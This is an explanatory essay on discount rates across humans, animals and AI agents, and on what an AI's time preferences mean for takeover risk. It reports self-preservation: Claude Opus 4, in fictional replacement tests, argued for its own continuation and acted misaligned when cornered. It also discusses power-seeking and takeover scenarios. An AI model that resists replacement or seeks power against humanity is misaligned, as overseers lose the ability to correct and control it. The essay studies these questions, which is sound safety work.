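# AI agents' discount rates, human time preferences and takeover risk

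## What is a discount rate, and why does it matter for predictions about AI?

A discount rate measures how quickly an outcome's value to an agent falls as the outcome moves further into the future. An agent here is anything that chooses actions to pursue goals, such as a person, an animal or an AI system. The higher the rate, the more impatient the agent. At a rate of zero, the agent values an outcome the same whenever it happens. Economists use discount rates to study saving and to judge public projects, and engineers write them into the software that trains some AI systems.

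Discount rates also underlie a dispute about whether a very capable AI would try to secure resources that pay off only centuries from now. One person might think it wouldn't bother, because the gain is so remote. Another might think it would care about little else, because the far future holds nearly all the time, matter and energy that anyone could ever use. Each has assumed a different discount rate, usually without stating it. At 2% a year, a gain 300 years away counts for about 1/380 of the same gain today, while at 0.1% a year it keeps 74% of its value.

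People tend to assume that an AI's discount rate would be like their own. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, warns against predicting an AI's motives this way, since an artificial mind need not share any of the drives that evolution gave to living things. His "orthogonality thesis" holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. As one example, he uses the philosopher Derek Parfit's imagined man who cares about pain in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any pain due on a future Tuesday. Bostrom takes no side on whether this is irrational, but points out that such a man could still be excellent at prediction and planning. If so, a highly intelligent AI could have a discount rate of zero or of 50% a year, and we could not tell which from its intelligence alone.

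### Exponential and hyperbolic discounting

The simplest rule takes the same proportion off an outcome's value in every period. If an outcome would be worth A now, then at a distance of t periods it is worth

V = A × γ^t

where γ (gamma) is the discount factor, the share of value left after one period of delay. Economists usually start from a rate r and write the factor as 1 / (1 + r), so a rate of 2% a year gives a factor of about 0.98. This is exponential discounting. The economist Paul Samuelson built it into a general model of choice over time in 1937. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, attribute the model's success largely to its simplicity and its likeness to the compound interest formula. Nobody had shown that people behave this way, and Samuelson himself called the assumption arbitrary.

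Discount rates are easier to compare as half-lives, the delays at which outcomes lose half their value. For an exponential discounter with rate r and discount factor γ, the half-life is ln 2 / ln(1 + r), or ln 2 / (−ln γ). A rate of 2% a year halves value in 35 years. In reinforcement learning, a way of training AI systems by reward, engineers state the discount factor per step, and a γ of 0.99 halves value in 69 steps. That is 69 seconds if the system acts once a second, or over two months if it acts once a day.

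Experiments on people and animals often fit a different curve better:

V = A / (1 + kD)

Here D is the delay and k sets how steeply value falls. This is hyperbolic discounting, in which value falls quickly over short delays and more slowly over long ones. Its half-life, the delay at which a reward loses half its value, is 1/k. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, give a k of about 0.013 per day for human controls, which is a half-life of about 77 days.

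We learn less from a hyperbolic agent's half-life than from an exponential agent's. If both have a half-life of 77 days, the value the exponential agent gives an outcome halves with every 77 days of delay, while the value the hyperbolic agent gives it halves over the first 77 days but takes another 154 to halve again. The hyperbolic agent values an outcome ten years away at about 2% of its immediate value, and the exponential agent values it at about five parts in a thousand trillion. Extrapolating from a person's choices about next month to their concern for the next century therefore depends heavily on which curve one assumes.

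The evidence that discount rates fall as delays lengthen is strongest for short delays. Frederick and colleagues describe a 1981 study in which the economist Richard Thaler asked people how much money, paid later, would be as good as $15 now. The median answers were $20 in a month, $50 in a year and $100 in ten years, which imply annual rates of 345%, 120% and 19%. But when Frederick and colleagues compared results across many studies and excluded those with horizons of a year or less, they found no sign that rates kept falling. It is therefore doubtful that a hyperbolic curve, which describes choices over days and months well, also applies over centuries.

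### Why a hyperbolic agent reverses its plans

The two curves differ in another way that matters for prediction. Suppose, as an invented example, that an agent can have $100 on a certain date or $150 sixty days later. It makes a plan one year before the first date and reconsiders when that date arrives. Both agents below have a 77-day half-life, which for the hyperbolic agent means a k of 0.013 per day.

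| Agent and moment of choice | Present value of the $100 | Present value of the $150 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic, a year before | $17 | $23 | Wait for $150 |
| Hyperbolic, on the date | $100 | $84 | Take $100 |
| Exponential, a year before | $3.73 | $3.26 | Take $100 |
| Exponential, on the date | $100 | $87 | Take $100 |

When the $100 is a year away, waiting sixty more days for the $150 raises the hyperbolic agent's divisor (1 + kD) from 5.7 to 6.5, an increase of 14%. The payment grows by 50%, so the agent prefers the $150. On the day the $100 is due, the same wait raises the divisor by 78%, from 1 to 1.78, and the agent prefers the $100. Its preference changes about 43 days before that date, although it has learned nothing new. The exponential agent multiplies value by 0.58 for any sixty-day delay, so it always values the $150 at 87% of the $100 and chooses the $100. A more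 patient exponential agent would always choose the $150.

Frederick and colleagues report reversals of this kind in both humans and pigeons. A person may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, yet prefer $100 now to $110 tomorrow. In the studies they review, subjects held both preferences at the same time. To infer that the same people would abandon their plan to wait for the $110 a month later, we must also assume that they would still discount in the same way.

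Economists call an agent time-consistent if it still prefers its original plan when the time comes to carry it out. Applying the same discount rate to every future year guarantees this only if the agent doesn't later change the rate. An agent that discounts at 2% a year today and 10% a year tomorrow can drop its plans just as the hyperbolic agent does, even though it discounts exponentially on both days.

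*An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (Miller and Yampolskiy, 2019) argues that a rational artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do most of the intellectual work that people do, would probably have time-inconsistent preferences. It calls it a trap to assume that a rational AI would be consistent. The paper is right that the usual axioms of rational choice don't require a constant discount rate. Its prediction is less secure, because an agent that foresees its own preference reversals has a motive to prevent them, and the paper itself considers how an AGI might try.

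### Four reasons to prefer sooner

An agent's choices reveal its discount rate but not the reason for it. Frederick and colleagues use "time discounting" for any reason to care less about a later consequence, and "time preference" only for preferring immediate utility to delayed utility. Four reasons for time discounting matter for AI.

*Pure time preference* is caring less about an outcome only because it comes later. Someone has a pure time preference if they think a headache next year matters less than an identical and equally certain headache today.

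*Hazard* is the chance that the agent dies, is replaced or otherwise loses the ability to bring about or enjoy the outcome. *Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026), which compares discounting across biology, economics and machine learning, also counts perishable rewards and disruptive events in the environment as hazards. A 2% chance each year of losing a reward halves its expected value in about 34 years, almost exactly as a 2% pure time preference would. In reinforcement learning, a discount factor (γ) of 0.99 can mean either that the agent cares 1% less about each step than about the one before, or that it faces a 1% chance at every step that everything ends.

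*Uncertainty* about the size of a reward also favours acting early, if the agent dislikes risk. Tannira and Bettencourt express this effect as a reduction in the reward's growth rate from g to g − ησ²/2, where σ measures how much the growth varies and η how strongly the agent dislikes risk. For example, if a reward grows 5% a year on average with a σ of 20%, an agent with an η of 2 finds it only as attractive as a reward with guaranteed growth of 1% a year (these numbers are again invented). The agent may therefore decline to wait, and an observer who knows only the 5% average will think it is much more impatient than it is.

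The last reason is that *an agent can use a resource in the meantime*. An agent that can earn 5% a year should prefer $1 today to $1.04 next year, even if it cares only about its wealth in a hundred years, because today's dollar will have grown to $1.05 by next year. So an AI that hurries to acquire money or computers may still be extremely patient. People also have reason to discount future money if they expect to be richer later, when an extra dollar will benefit them less. Greaves, in *Discounting for climate change*, frames discounting as an investment decision, in which the discount factor for a future date is the most consumption worth giving up today to gain one unit on that date.

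Economists combine several of these reasons in the Ramsey rule, which HM Treasury's *Social Discount Rates for Cost Benefit Analysis* gives as

social discount rate = ρ + ηg

In this formula, g is the yearly growth of consumption per person, and η is how quickly extra consumption loses value as people grow richer. ρ is the rate at which society discounts well-being itself, which includes pure time preference as one component. If ρ were zero, η were 1 and growth were 2%, a government would discount future money at 2% a year while caring equally about every generation.

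Of the four reasons, only pure time preference is about how an agent values time. The others depend on its circumstances, its beliefs about them, and how it feels about risk and extra wealth. All four together make up its effective discount rate, which is the rate implied by its behavior. Suppose an AI has no pure time preference but expects a 30% chance each year of being replaced. For any goal that it must be present to achieve, it will act as though value halves about every two years. If the threat of replacement is removed, it will become perfectly patient. An AI that instead cares 30% less about each year than the one before would behave the same way at first, but removing the threat would not change its behavior.

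According to Tannira and Bettencourt, an agent should wait while its reward grows faster than its discount rate, and act when the two are equal. If a reward starts at nothing and gains the same amount every year, its proportional growth in year t is 1/t, so an agent with a 5% discount rate should collect it in year 20. They also point out that slow growth in the reward produces the same behaviour as fast discounting, so researchers cannot infer an agent's discount rate solely from when it acts.

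### Three meanings of "horizon"

People discussing AI often confuse how far ahead a system cares about outcomes, how far ahead it can plan, and how long a task it can finish. "Horizon" can mean any of these. Rios-Sialer and colleagues use "time horizon" for the future moment at which an agent evaluates outcomes and "temporal scope" for the period over which it weighs results, both of which concern what the agent takes into account. People who test AI systems more often use "time horizon" for the length of task a system can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

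A system's ability to plan ahead is easily confused with how much weight it gives to future outcomes. Only the final result counts toward a weak chess program's goal, but its play looks short-sighted because it searches only a few moves ahead. It takes a piece offered as bait and loses the game ten moves later. With a faster processor, it would decline the bait without any change in its goal. Conversely, a system could complete a month-long engineering project without a mistake and give no weight to anything that happens after delivery. Progress on long tasks is evidence of ability, but it does not by itself show that a system has a low discount rate.

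### Reinforcement learning, instrumental convergence and takeover

In reinforcement learning, a system acts in a series of steps and receives a numerical score, called the reward. The training algorithm makes the system more likely to choose actions that lead to high reward. Because an action can affect rewards much later, the algorithm adds up the rewards that follow it, weighted by 1, γ, γ² and so on, where γ is the discount factor. If γ is zero, only the immediate reward counts. Tannira and Bettencourt note that the field mostly treats γ as a setting that engineers choose for computational convenience. γ is part of the training calculation, and a trained system could have goals that discount the future at a different rate, or not at all.

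Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with many different final goals would seek the same means. Bostrom's list of these means includes survival, keeping one's present goals, better technology and more resources. An AI built to calculate the digits of pi would have reason to acquire more computers because they would let it calculate more digits. Bostrom allows exceptions, such as an agent whose very high discount rate gives it less reason to invest. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow tested the thesis with decision theory by supposing that an agent's desires are picked at random. He found that such agents would have some general tendencies, including to preserve their desires and to favour choices that leave less to chance.

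Takeover means that an AI, or a group of AIs, disempowers humanity against its will. An AI could attempt this without hating people. In Bostrom's account, the pi-calculating AI would cooperate as long as cooperation produced the most digits, and would turn on humanity if it expected more digits from doing so. *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* points out that classic versions of this argument rely on an assumption about AIs' ability to take over the world, and that the AI's choice is more complicated without it. If an attempt might fail, the AI risks losing what it could have gained by cooperating, while most of the benefits of success would come later. The choice therefore depends partly on how much the AI discounts the future.

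## Why do humans discount the future as they do?

### Measured rates

Human discount rates vary so much between studies that no single figure describes them. Frederick and colleagues tabulated the studies they could find up to 2002, and the implied annual rates ran from −6%, a mild preference for later rewards, to infinity. The estimates did not converge over time. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) cites a more recent meta-analysis of experiments that puts the average at about 33% a year. Economists who model whole economies usually assume about 5%, because the figure has to fit observed interest rates and investment.

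Experiments often ask about imaginary money, but decisions with real consequences give scattered answers too. Frederick and colleagues report these:

| Decision | Implied annual discount rate |
|---|---|
| Buying an air conditioner that is cheap to buy but costly to run | 17–20% |
| The same trade-off for an electric water heater | 243% |
| Accepting a more dangerous job for higher pay | 1–14% |
| Paying for a safer car | 11–17% |
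| Saving over a lifetime | 4–14% |

Someone who buys a wasteful water heater may simply not know what it will cost to run. Ignorance is less likely to explain the choices US military personnel made when the services were shrinking. More than 60,000 of them could choose between a lump sum and yearly payments. An enlisted member at one pay grade with nine years' service could take $22,283 at once or $3,714 a year for eighteen years, about $66,900 in all. In general, anyone with a discount rate below 17.5% should have taken the yearly payments, and the interest rate at the time was 7%. Over half the officers and over 90% of the enlisted personnel took the lump sum.

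Psychologists often measure discounting with a 27-item questionnaire named after Kris Kirby, each item offering a smaller sum now or a larger one later. The earlier k of about 0.013 per day for humans comes from this questionnaire, and Rios-Sialer and colleagues report values below 0.005 for language models on it. Someone with a k of 0.013 finds $100 today as good as $139 in thirty days or $575 in a year. The thirty-day trade is equivalent to an annual interest rate of about 5,400%. Story, Moutoussis and Dolan (2016), in *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders*, report that people tend to score much the same when they repeat such tests under similar conditions, and that steeper discounting goes with smoking, illicit drug use and credit card debt.

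An explanation of human discounting has to cover both the discount rate of a few percent a year that people apply when saving for old age and the very high rates they apply to rewards a month away.

### Children and the 2% rate

In *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection* (1994), Rogers tried to derive the long-run discount rate from genetics. He assumed that human time preferences have reached an evolutionary equilibrium, meaning that no mutation that changed them would spread. People should then be indifferent between two options exactly when both do equally well at passing on their genes.

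Suppose a gene leads its bearer, the donor, to give up a little chance of survival now in order to improve someone else's chance of survival τ years later. Whether the gene spreads depends partly on the "reproductive value" v of each person, which is roughly the number of children they can still expect. It also depends on relatedness r, the chance that the recipient carries the same gene, which is 1/2 for a child. Finally, if the population grows at a rate ρ, each later birth makes up a smaller share of it. The gene neither spreads nor dies out when

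later gain / present cost = v(donor) × e^(ρτ) / (r × v(recipient))

Rogers's main result comes from a simple case. A mother gives something up for a child who will benefit one generation later, at the age she is now. Their reproductive values are equal and cancel. If the population is constant, e^(ρτ) is 1 and only relatedness, which is 1/2, remains, so the child must gain twice what the mother gives up. Value therefore halves with each generation, a discount rate of ln 2 per generation. Rogers puts this at about 2% a year, which corresponds to generations of roughly 35 years. He expected the long-term interest rate, after inflation, to settle at the same level, because people borrow and lend until the market rate matches their own discount rate.

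The 2% figure is close to the low end of the discount rates that people show when they save, but the match may be a coincidence. Robson and Szentes (2008), in a comment on Rogers's paper that is also titled *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, accept his basic method but reject his figure. Rogers's argument depends on parents dividing resources so that one more unit would do equal good whether they or their child had it. Robson and Szentes show that parents need not divide resources this way. If a parent does best to keep everything, for example, the trade-off between parent and child no longer determines the discount rate.

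### Disasters that strike everyone at once

A simpler model leaves out gifts between relatives and asks how many births next year would make up for one birth this year. Robson and Samuelson (2008), in *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty*, begin with a population in which each person survives the year with probability S, independently of everyone else, and which grows by a factor φ each year. A birth planned for next year happens only if the parent lives, so it counts for S times as much. It also joins a larger population, so its share shrinks by a further factor of φ. A year's delay therefore multiplies the value of a birth by S/φ, and the discount rate is

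ln φ − ln S = population growth rate + death rate

Under the formula, more dangerous surroundings don't necessarily make people more impatient. If deaths rise equally at every age and parents have as many children as before, population growth falls by as much as mortality rises, so their sum stays the same. The discount rate rises only if people also have more children, as they must for the population to stay the same size.

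Robson and Samuelson then compare the formula with data. Studies of modern hunter-gatherers suggest that annual death rates over human evolution ran from about 1% for ten-year-olds to 4% for sixty-year-olds, while average population growth was close to zero. The formula therefore predicts discount rates of 1% to 4%, but some estimates for modern people reach 12% to 20%.

One explanation for part of the gap is that people's deaths are not independent. Droughts and epidemics kill many people in the same year, and such shared risks slow a population's growth more than separate risks with the same average death rate. For example, a population that doubles one year and halves the next ends up where it started, even though the average of its yearly growth factors, 2 and 1/2, is 1.25.

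An invented example shows how this raises the discount rate. Suppose 98% of people survive an ordinary year, but about once a century a disaster leaves only 10% alive. The average death rate is then 2.9% a year, and the population has to grow by about 2.3% in every ordinary year to keep its size over the long run. In those years, anyone who delays a birth by a year runs a 2% risk of dying first and also falls about 2.3% behind the growing population. Selection therefore favours a discount rate of about 4.3%, well above the average death rate.

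Disasters of this kind probably can't explain the whole gap. For selection to favour a 12% discount rate with the same ordinary death rate, the population would have to grow by about 10% a year between disasters, doubling every seven years. No human population could sustain that by births alone.

The evolutionary models also disagree about how discounting changes with age. Rogers predicts that young adults discount faster than their elders, which agrees with the decline across the lifespan that Story and colleagues report. *The Evolutionary Theory of Time Preferences and Intergenerational Transfers* concludes that discount rates probably fall with age and then rise again. Robson and Samuelson find that rates can fall with age when disasters affect some ages more than others. But the rate in their model depends on a person's age, not on how far away the reward is, so the model can't explain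 why people reverse their plans.

### Mortality and extinction

People who care about their children have less to lose from delay, because if they die before a benefit arrives, their children may still enjoy it, unless everyone dies at once. Growiec and Prettner model individual death and human extinction separately. In each period, humanity dies out with probability M, and if it survives, each person dies with probability m. They leave out every other reason to discount.

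A selfish person has to survive both risks to enjoy the future, so their discount factor is (1 − M)(1 − m). The head of a dynasty who counts every descendant's well-being equally also gains from births. If births exactly replace deaths, individual mortality, m, cancels out and the factor is 1 − M. Growiec and Prettner add a "selfish gene" case in which a birth only partly makes up for a death, because a child carries half of each parent's genes. A parameter α, between 0 and 1, measures how much of the genetic lineage each birth preserves.

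The table shows what these formulas give for invented values: a 2% yearly chance of death, a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction, a constant population and an α of 0.5.

| Whose benefit counts | Discount factor | Approximate annual rate |
|---|---|---|
| One selfish person | (1 − M)(1 − m) | 2.1% |
| A genetic lineage | (1 − M)(1 − m)^(1 − α) | 1.1% |
| A dynasty, with all generations equal | 1 − M | 0.1% |

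A person's discount rate can thus differ twentyfold depending on whom they care about, even if the dangers they face stay the same. The model also produces what Growiec and Prettner call a paradox. If people come to believe extinction is more likely, they discount the future more and have less reason to invest in preventing it. The exception is a measure they expect to reduce the risk itself, because its success would also make the future worth more to them.

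Their model describes what a person with certain beliefs and concerns should do, but it is less convincing as an account of the time preferences humans inherited. A disaster that kills everyone removes patient and impatient families alike, so it can't favour either. Collins makes this point in *Impatience and aggregate risk* using an imaginary population that either doubles every year or dies out. Only the years in which it survives affect which preferences persist. Any effect of extinction risk on human impatience must therefore come mainly through what people believe, and Growiec and Prettner stress that beliefs about the risk, not the true risk, enter the calculation.

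### Why the curve is hyperbolic

None of these models predicts rates close to those at which people discount the next month, or explains why those rates fall so quickly as the delay grows. *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates* (Sozou, 1998) offers a possible explanation for the fall, which is that a promised reward may never arrive and the person waiting doesn't know how large this risk is.

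If the hazard rate were a known constant λ, the chance that the reward was still available after a time t would be

P(t) = e^(−λt)

A person who cared only about the expected value of the reward would multiply its size by P(t), and so would discount exponentially. Sozou instead lets λ take any value from zero upwards, with low values more likely than high ones. He gives it an exponential probability distribution with mean k:

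f(λ) = (1/k) × e^(−λ/k)

To find the overall chance that the reward survives, we weight the survival curve for each possible λ by the probability of that λ and add them up. With both integrals running from zero to infinity,

P(t) = ∫ (1/k) e^(−λ/k) e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k) ∫ e^(−λ(1/k + t)) dλ

The integral of e^(−cλ) over that range is 1/c. Here c is 1/k + t, so

P(t) = (1/k) × 1 / (1/k + t) = 1 / (1 + kt)

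This is exactly the hyperbolic curve, although each possible hazard rate on its own gives an exponential one. As Said (2018) explains in *Hyperbolic discounting*, a deal that has survived 80 months probably has a low hazard rate, so it will probably survive to 100 months. In Sozou's model, the expected hazard after a time t without mishap is k / (1 + kt). If k is 0.013, the expected hazard starts at 1.3% a day, halves after 77 days, and falls to 0.23% a day after a year. Other distributions of hazard rates also make the discount rate fall with delay, but the exact hyperbola depends on the distribution Sozou chose.

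If hazard explains people's answers to the Kirby questionnaire, it must be mostly the chance of losing the reward, for example through a broken promise, rather than the chance of dying. Interpreting k as the chance of dying would imply a 1.3% daily risk, more than a hundred times the death rates that Robson and Samuelson give for hunter-gatherers.

Story and colleagues describe a test that partly supports Sozou. Participants' estimates of their chance of receiving a delayed reward fell hyperbolically with delay, and people whose estimates fell faster also discounted more steeply. *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* points out that Sozou also assumes a delayed reward is worth exactly its expected value. That assumption excludes a simple dislike of waiting, which the correlation doesn't rule out.

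Sozou's model also can't explain, by itself, why people abandon plans when nothing has gone wrong. Take the earlier choice between $100 a year from now and $150 sixty days after that. The hyperbolic agent planned to wait for the $150, but a year later it valued the $150 at only $84 and took the $100. An agent that follows Sozou's reasoning and learns from experience would still wait, because a year without mishap lowers its estimate of the hazard and it now values the $150 at $132. It would change its mind only if it ignored that evidence or if something besides the hazard affected its choice.

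Appetite is a plausible explanation. Frederick and colleagues discuss the idea that hunger, craving and similar states make a reward more attractive when it is near. Smelling food can have the same effect as knowing it will be available soon. On this account, a dieter who plans to skip dessert and then eats it does so because of appetite, not because they have recalculated a risk.

### Animals and the cost of waiting

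Humans share this pattern with other animals. Said notes that pigeons, rats and monkeys show hyperbolic discounting, and Growiec and Prettner cite reviews that found impatience in a wide range of species. The pattern therefore can't depend on knowing about interest rates or understanding death.

Story and colleagues derive the same curve from the needs of an animal that has to find its food. While it waits for one reward it can't look for another. Suppose it wants as much food per unit of time as possible, and that even an "immediate" item takes a time m to collect. It will be indifferent between a small reward r now and a larger reward R after an extra delay d when both give the same rate of return:

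r / m = R / (m + d)

Rearranging gives r / R = 1 / (1 + d/m), a hyperbola with k equal to 1/m, without assuming any risk. An animal that needs ten seconds to collect the nearest item should treat a further ten-second wait as halving a reward's value.

Animals should also be less willing to wait when there is plenty of food elsewhere, so patience should vary with how a species lives. Hyperbolic discount curves in several species are consistent with this idea but don't confirm it, because uncertain hazards would also produce them. Story and colleagues illustrate the opportunity cost of waiting with a lawyer who is paid by the hour on weekdays. She might buy a quick sandwich on a Tuesday but queue for a better lunch on a Saturday, when waiting doesn't lose her any pay. Her taste in food and her concern for the future are the same on both days.

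Growth gives animals another reason to take food early, since a young animal can use the food to grow larger. This also produces hyperbolic discounting if the gains from growth just add up, but the discounting is exponential if each gain speeds up further growth, as with compound interest.

### How much of this is pure time preference?

Evolutionary models based on death and reproduction predict discount rates of a few percent a year, even when they include disasters. Laboratory studies find an average of about 33% a year, and often hundreds or thousands of percent over short delays. The models may be incomplete, or the experiments may be measuring something other than time preference.

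There are good reasons to doubt that the experiments measure impatience. As Frederick and colleagues explain, people with access to banks don't have to spend money on the day they receive it. Someone with savings that earn 4% should choose $150 next year over $100 today, however impatient they are, because they can spend $100 of their savings now and replace it when the $150 arrives. If they choose the $100, it must be for some other reason, such as doubting that the $150 will be paid or not thinking of their savings.

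One experiment asked participants to imagine that a "financially solid" institute owed them money but was temporarily short of funds. Their answers implied annual discount rates of 9% to 60%. But they had good reason to doubt that the institute would pay, and they had lived through three-digit inflation. Frederick and colleagues think there might be no pure time preference left if such influences were removed.

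People seem to prefer immediate rewards partly because they are certain. In a Dutch experiment by Gideon Keren and Peter Roelofsma, 82% of one group preferred 100 florins immediately to 110 florins in a month. A second group chose between a 50% chance of each payment, and only 39% preferred the earlier one. Someone who multiplied value by probability and discounted for delay would make the same choice in both cases.

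Money is also a poor stand-in for what natural selection acted on. Robson and Samuelson suggest that evolution gave people desires for food, shelter and status because this was easier than making them calculate their reproductive prospects. Those desires were useful before savings accounts existed, but they may not produce sensible choices about a bank transfer in six months. Experiments on other goods have had mixed results. Some studies of health and years of life found annual discount rates of 0% to 3%, but the meta-analysis that Growiec and Prettner cite found people less patient about health than about money.

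The models are worst at explaining why people care about the distant future. Relatedness halves with each generation, so a descendant ten generations away carries about a thousandth of a person's genes. Yet people endow universities and worry about long-lived nuclear waste. Rogers accepts that a model based on natural selection predicts less well where people learn their preferences from their culture, but he thinks the loss of accuracy may be small. That is plausible for saving for one's children, but much less so for concern about strangers in the year 2500, which does nothing to increase the number of a person's own descendants.

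People also resist their own impatience. Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch let a group of executive students at MIT choose deadlines for three papers, with a penalty of 1% for each day late. The students could have made all three due at the end of the semester, but many chose earlier deadlines. A discount rate estimated from someone's impulsive choices may therefore be one they would prefer not to have.

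### The causes with the best support

The evidence supports several causes of human discounting, which operate over different delays:

- *Doubt that the reward will arrive* can explain steep discounting over days and months, and why it becomes shallower. It has direct experimental support, though people also value certainty for its own sake.
- *The cost of waiting* gives both people and foraging animals a reason to hurry, even when a reward is certain.
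- *Appetites that grow stronger when a reward is near* are a plausible reason for abandoning plans, which doubt alone doesn't explain.
- *The risk of dying first* accounts for perhaps 1% to 4% a year. That is enough to matter for retirement savings but far too little to explain answers to the Kirby questionnaire.
- *Competition to leave descendants* could add a few percent a year, especially where disasters strike whole populations. This rests mainly on theory, and Rogers's figure of 2% is in doubt.

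Pure time preference may contribute as well, but these studies don't separate it from the other causes well enough to show how much.

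## Which causes of human impatience would an artificial agent share?

An artificial agent could share some causes of human impatience but not others. It does not age or get hungrier as a meal approaches, but its developers can switch it off, people can break their promises to it, and it can lose opportunities by waiting.

### Death and retirement

A person has one body and dies with it. A language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that computers use to produce its answers. The file doesn't age, and anyone who has it can copy it, keep the copies in different buildings, or stop running the model and restart it years later. The prospect of death therefore gives an AI much less reason to hurry than it gives a person.

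Backups protect well against accidents. If each of five copies has an independent 10% chance of failing in a given year, the chance that all five fail is 1 in 100,000. But backups help little if the developer decides to delete every copy at once. If the chance of such a decision is 1% a year, the model's yearly risk stays at about 1% whether there are five copies or five hundred. Robson and Samuelson distinguished deaths that strike people separately from disasters that strike everyone at once, and copying protects an AI mainly against the first kind of risk.

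Developers also retire models soon after release by no longer offering them, without deleting anything. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on April 23, 2026, according to TechRadar's *'We love you, and we want you to win'* (2026). Business Today's *OpenAI to retire GPT 5.5 from ChatGPT, Work and Codex* gave October 14, 174 days later, as the date it would leave ChatGPT. OpenAI's late-November user guide, *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, no longer lists it. GPT-5.5 didn't stop running in October, though, because outside developers could still use it in their own software through OpenAI's API.

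Models generally last longer on the API. OpenAI set December 11, 2026 as the end of API access to the August 2025 version of GPT-5, which gives it a service life of 16 months. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists the Claude models retired during 2026, which had lasted between 12 and 25 months, counting from the version dates in their names. Companies retire models mostly because of cost. TechRadar's *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that OpenAI generally retires models that are two generations old to free computing power for newer ones.

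Anthropic lists September 22, 2027 as the earliest date on which it would retire Claude Opus 5.5. An agent that relied on this date, and had to stay in service to achieve its goal, would hardly discount anything that happened before it and would steeply discount whatever came afterwards. If retirement instead came at random, after an average of 14 months, the agent would value an outcome half as much for every ten months of delay. Discounting based on the listed date is almost the opposite of human discounting, which is steepest at the start. It also wouldn't lead to the preference reversals of a hyperbolic agent, because the risk depends on the date, not on the length of the wait.

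### What the agent wants to preserve

How much any of this matters to an AI depends on what it wants to continue.

| What the agent wants to preserve | What would end it | Likely duration |
|---|---|---|
| This running copy | The end of its task or conversation | Minutes to days |
| The model's place in service | Retirement by the developer | About six months to two years |
| The weights | Loss or deletion of every copy | Perhaps as long as the developer exists |
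| The goal's influence on the world | Replacement by agents or people with other goals | No fixed limit |

An agent that cares only about its running copy has the shortest time horizon, because developers usually run a copy of a model for a single conversation or task. If the copy must be present to enjoy an outcome, that outcome is worth nothing to the agent after the copy stops running. The agent's effective discount rate would therefore be extremely high even if it had no pure time preference.

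Weights can last far longer. Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly or uses heavily inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. An agent that wanted only for its weights to exist would have little to fear from retirement if it expected Anthropic to survive and keep its promise. OpenAI's retirement policy contains no similar promise.

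A model in storage achieves nothing, however, so an agent that wants to get something done has to estimate the chance that someone will run its weights again. Retirement doesn't always end a model's use. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o when it released GPT-5, restored it after some paying users asked for more time, and later set February 13, 2026 for its removal from ChatGPT (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on January 5, 2026 but kept it available to paying users, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* (2026). The company hopes to make other old models public again but hasn't committed to doing so. An agent facing retirement therefore doesn't know when it will run again, or whether it will.

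An agent that cares about its goal's influence might even welcome retirement if its successor shared that goal. For example, an AI that wants a disease cured should prefer to be replaced by a more capable model with the same aim, because that model would cure it sooner. If the successor had a different aim, the AI would lose its influence on the day it was replaced, and stored copies would not make up for the loss unless someone ran them. Retraining can be just as bad for the goal, because the developer may adjust the weights until the model, though still in service, pursues something else.

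A successor might also share the goal only in part. Rogers derived the figure for human discounting from the fact that a child carries half of a parent's genes, so value halves with each generation of about 35 years. Model generations are much shorter. If a new model replaced the old one every six months and put half as much effort into its predecessor's goal, the value of what successors achieved would halve every six months. If each successor kept the whole goal, replacement would add nothing to the discount rate, however often it happened.

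Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4 provide a little evidence about which of these things existing models act to protect. Anthropic reports that in fictional scenarios where the model faced replacement, it argued for its continued existence, especially if its successor did not share its values. It strongly preferred ethical means, but engaged in misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour contrary to its developers' intentions, when the scenario offered no other option. The stronger reaction to a successor with different values suggests that the fate of its goals made a difference. But Opus 4 also objected to replacement in general, so its goals can't have been the only factor.

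Interviews with models about their retirement suggest something similar but are weaker evidence. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 3 described itself as "at peace" with retirement while hoping that its "spark" would endure in future models. Claude Sonnet 3.6 was broadly neutral. Anthropic cautions that the setting can bias such answers. Language models also learn from much human writing about death and legacy, and may repeat its sentiments without having any stable preference about what survives.

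### Broken promises, appetite and the cost of waiting

The best-supported explanation for human impatience over days and months is doubt that the reward will arrive. Sozou's derivation of the hyperbolic curve requires only that the agent be unsure how large this risk is, so it applies equally well to an AI. An AI offered computing time next year in return for good behaviour now would have to consider that its developer might change policy, go bankrupt or replace it first. Anthropic has committed to recording the preferences of models it retires, but not to acting on them. It has acted on some, including Claude Sonnet 3.6's request for a standard interview process and Opus 3's request for a way to share its reflections.

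An AI that judged risks better than people do would discount promises less hyperbolically. If it could narrow its estimate of the risk that a promise will be broken to a single constant rate, its discounting would be exponential. It could still be impatient if that rate were high, for example if it correctly concluded that its developer breaks half its promises every year.

Appetite has no obvious counterpart in an artificial agent. An agent can pursue a goal without a craving that strengthens as the reward gets closer, and without that craving it lacks one of the main reasons people abandon their plans. Training could still produce something similar, such as a tendency to abandon a long task for an easy one that can be finished at once. Only testing could establish whether a particular system has this tendency.

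Waiting for a reward can keep an AI from other work, just as it can keep an animal from foraging, but an AI can run a second copy that works while the first waits. The only loss is then the computing power the waiting copy uses, which is almost none if it switches itself off until the reward arrives. Under the foraging model, an AI with spare computers therefore has little reason to discount future rewards.

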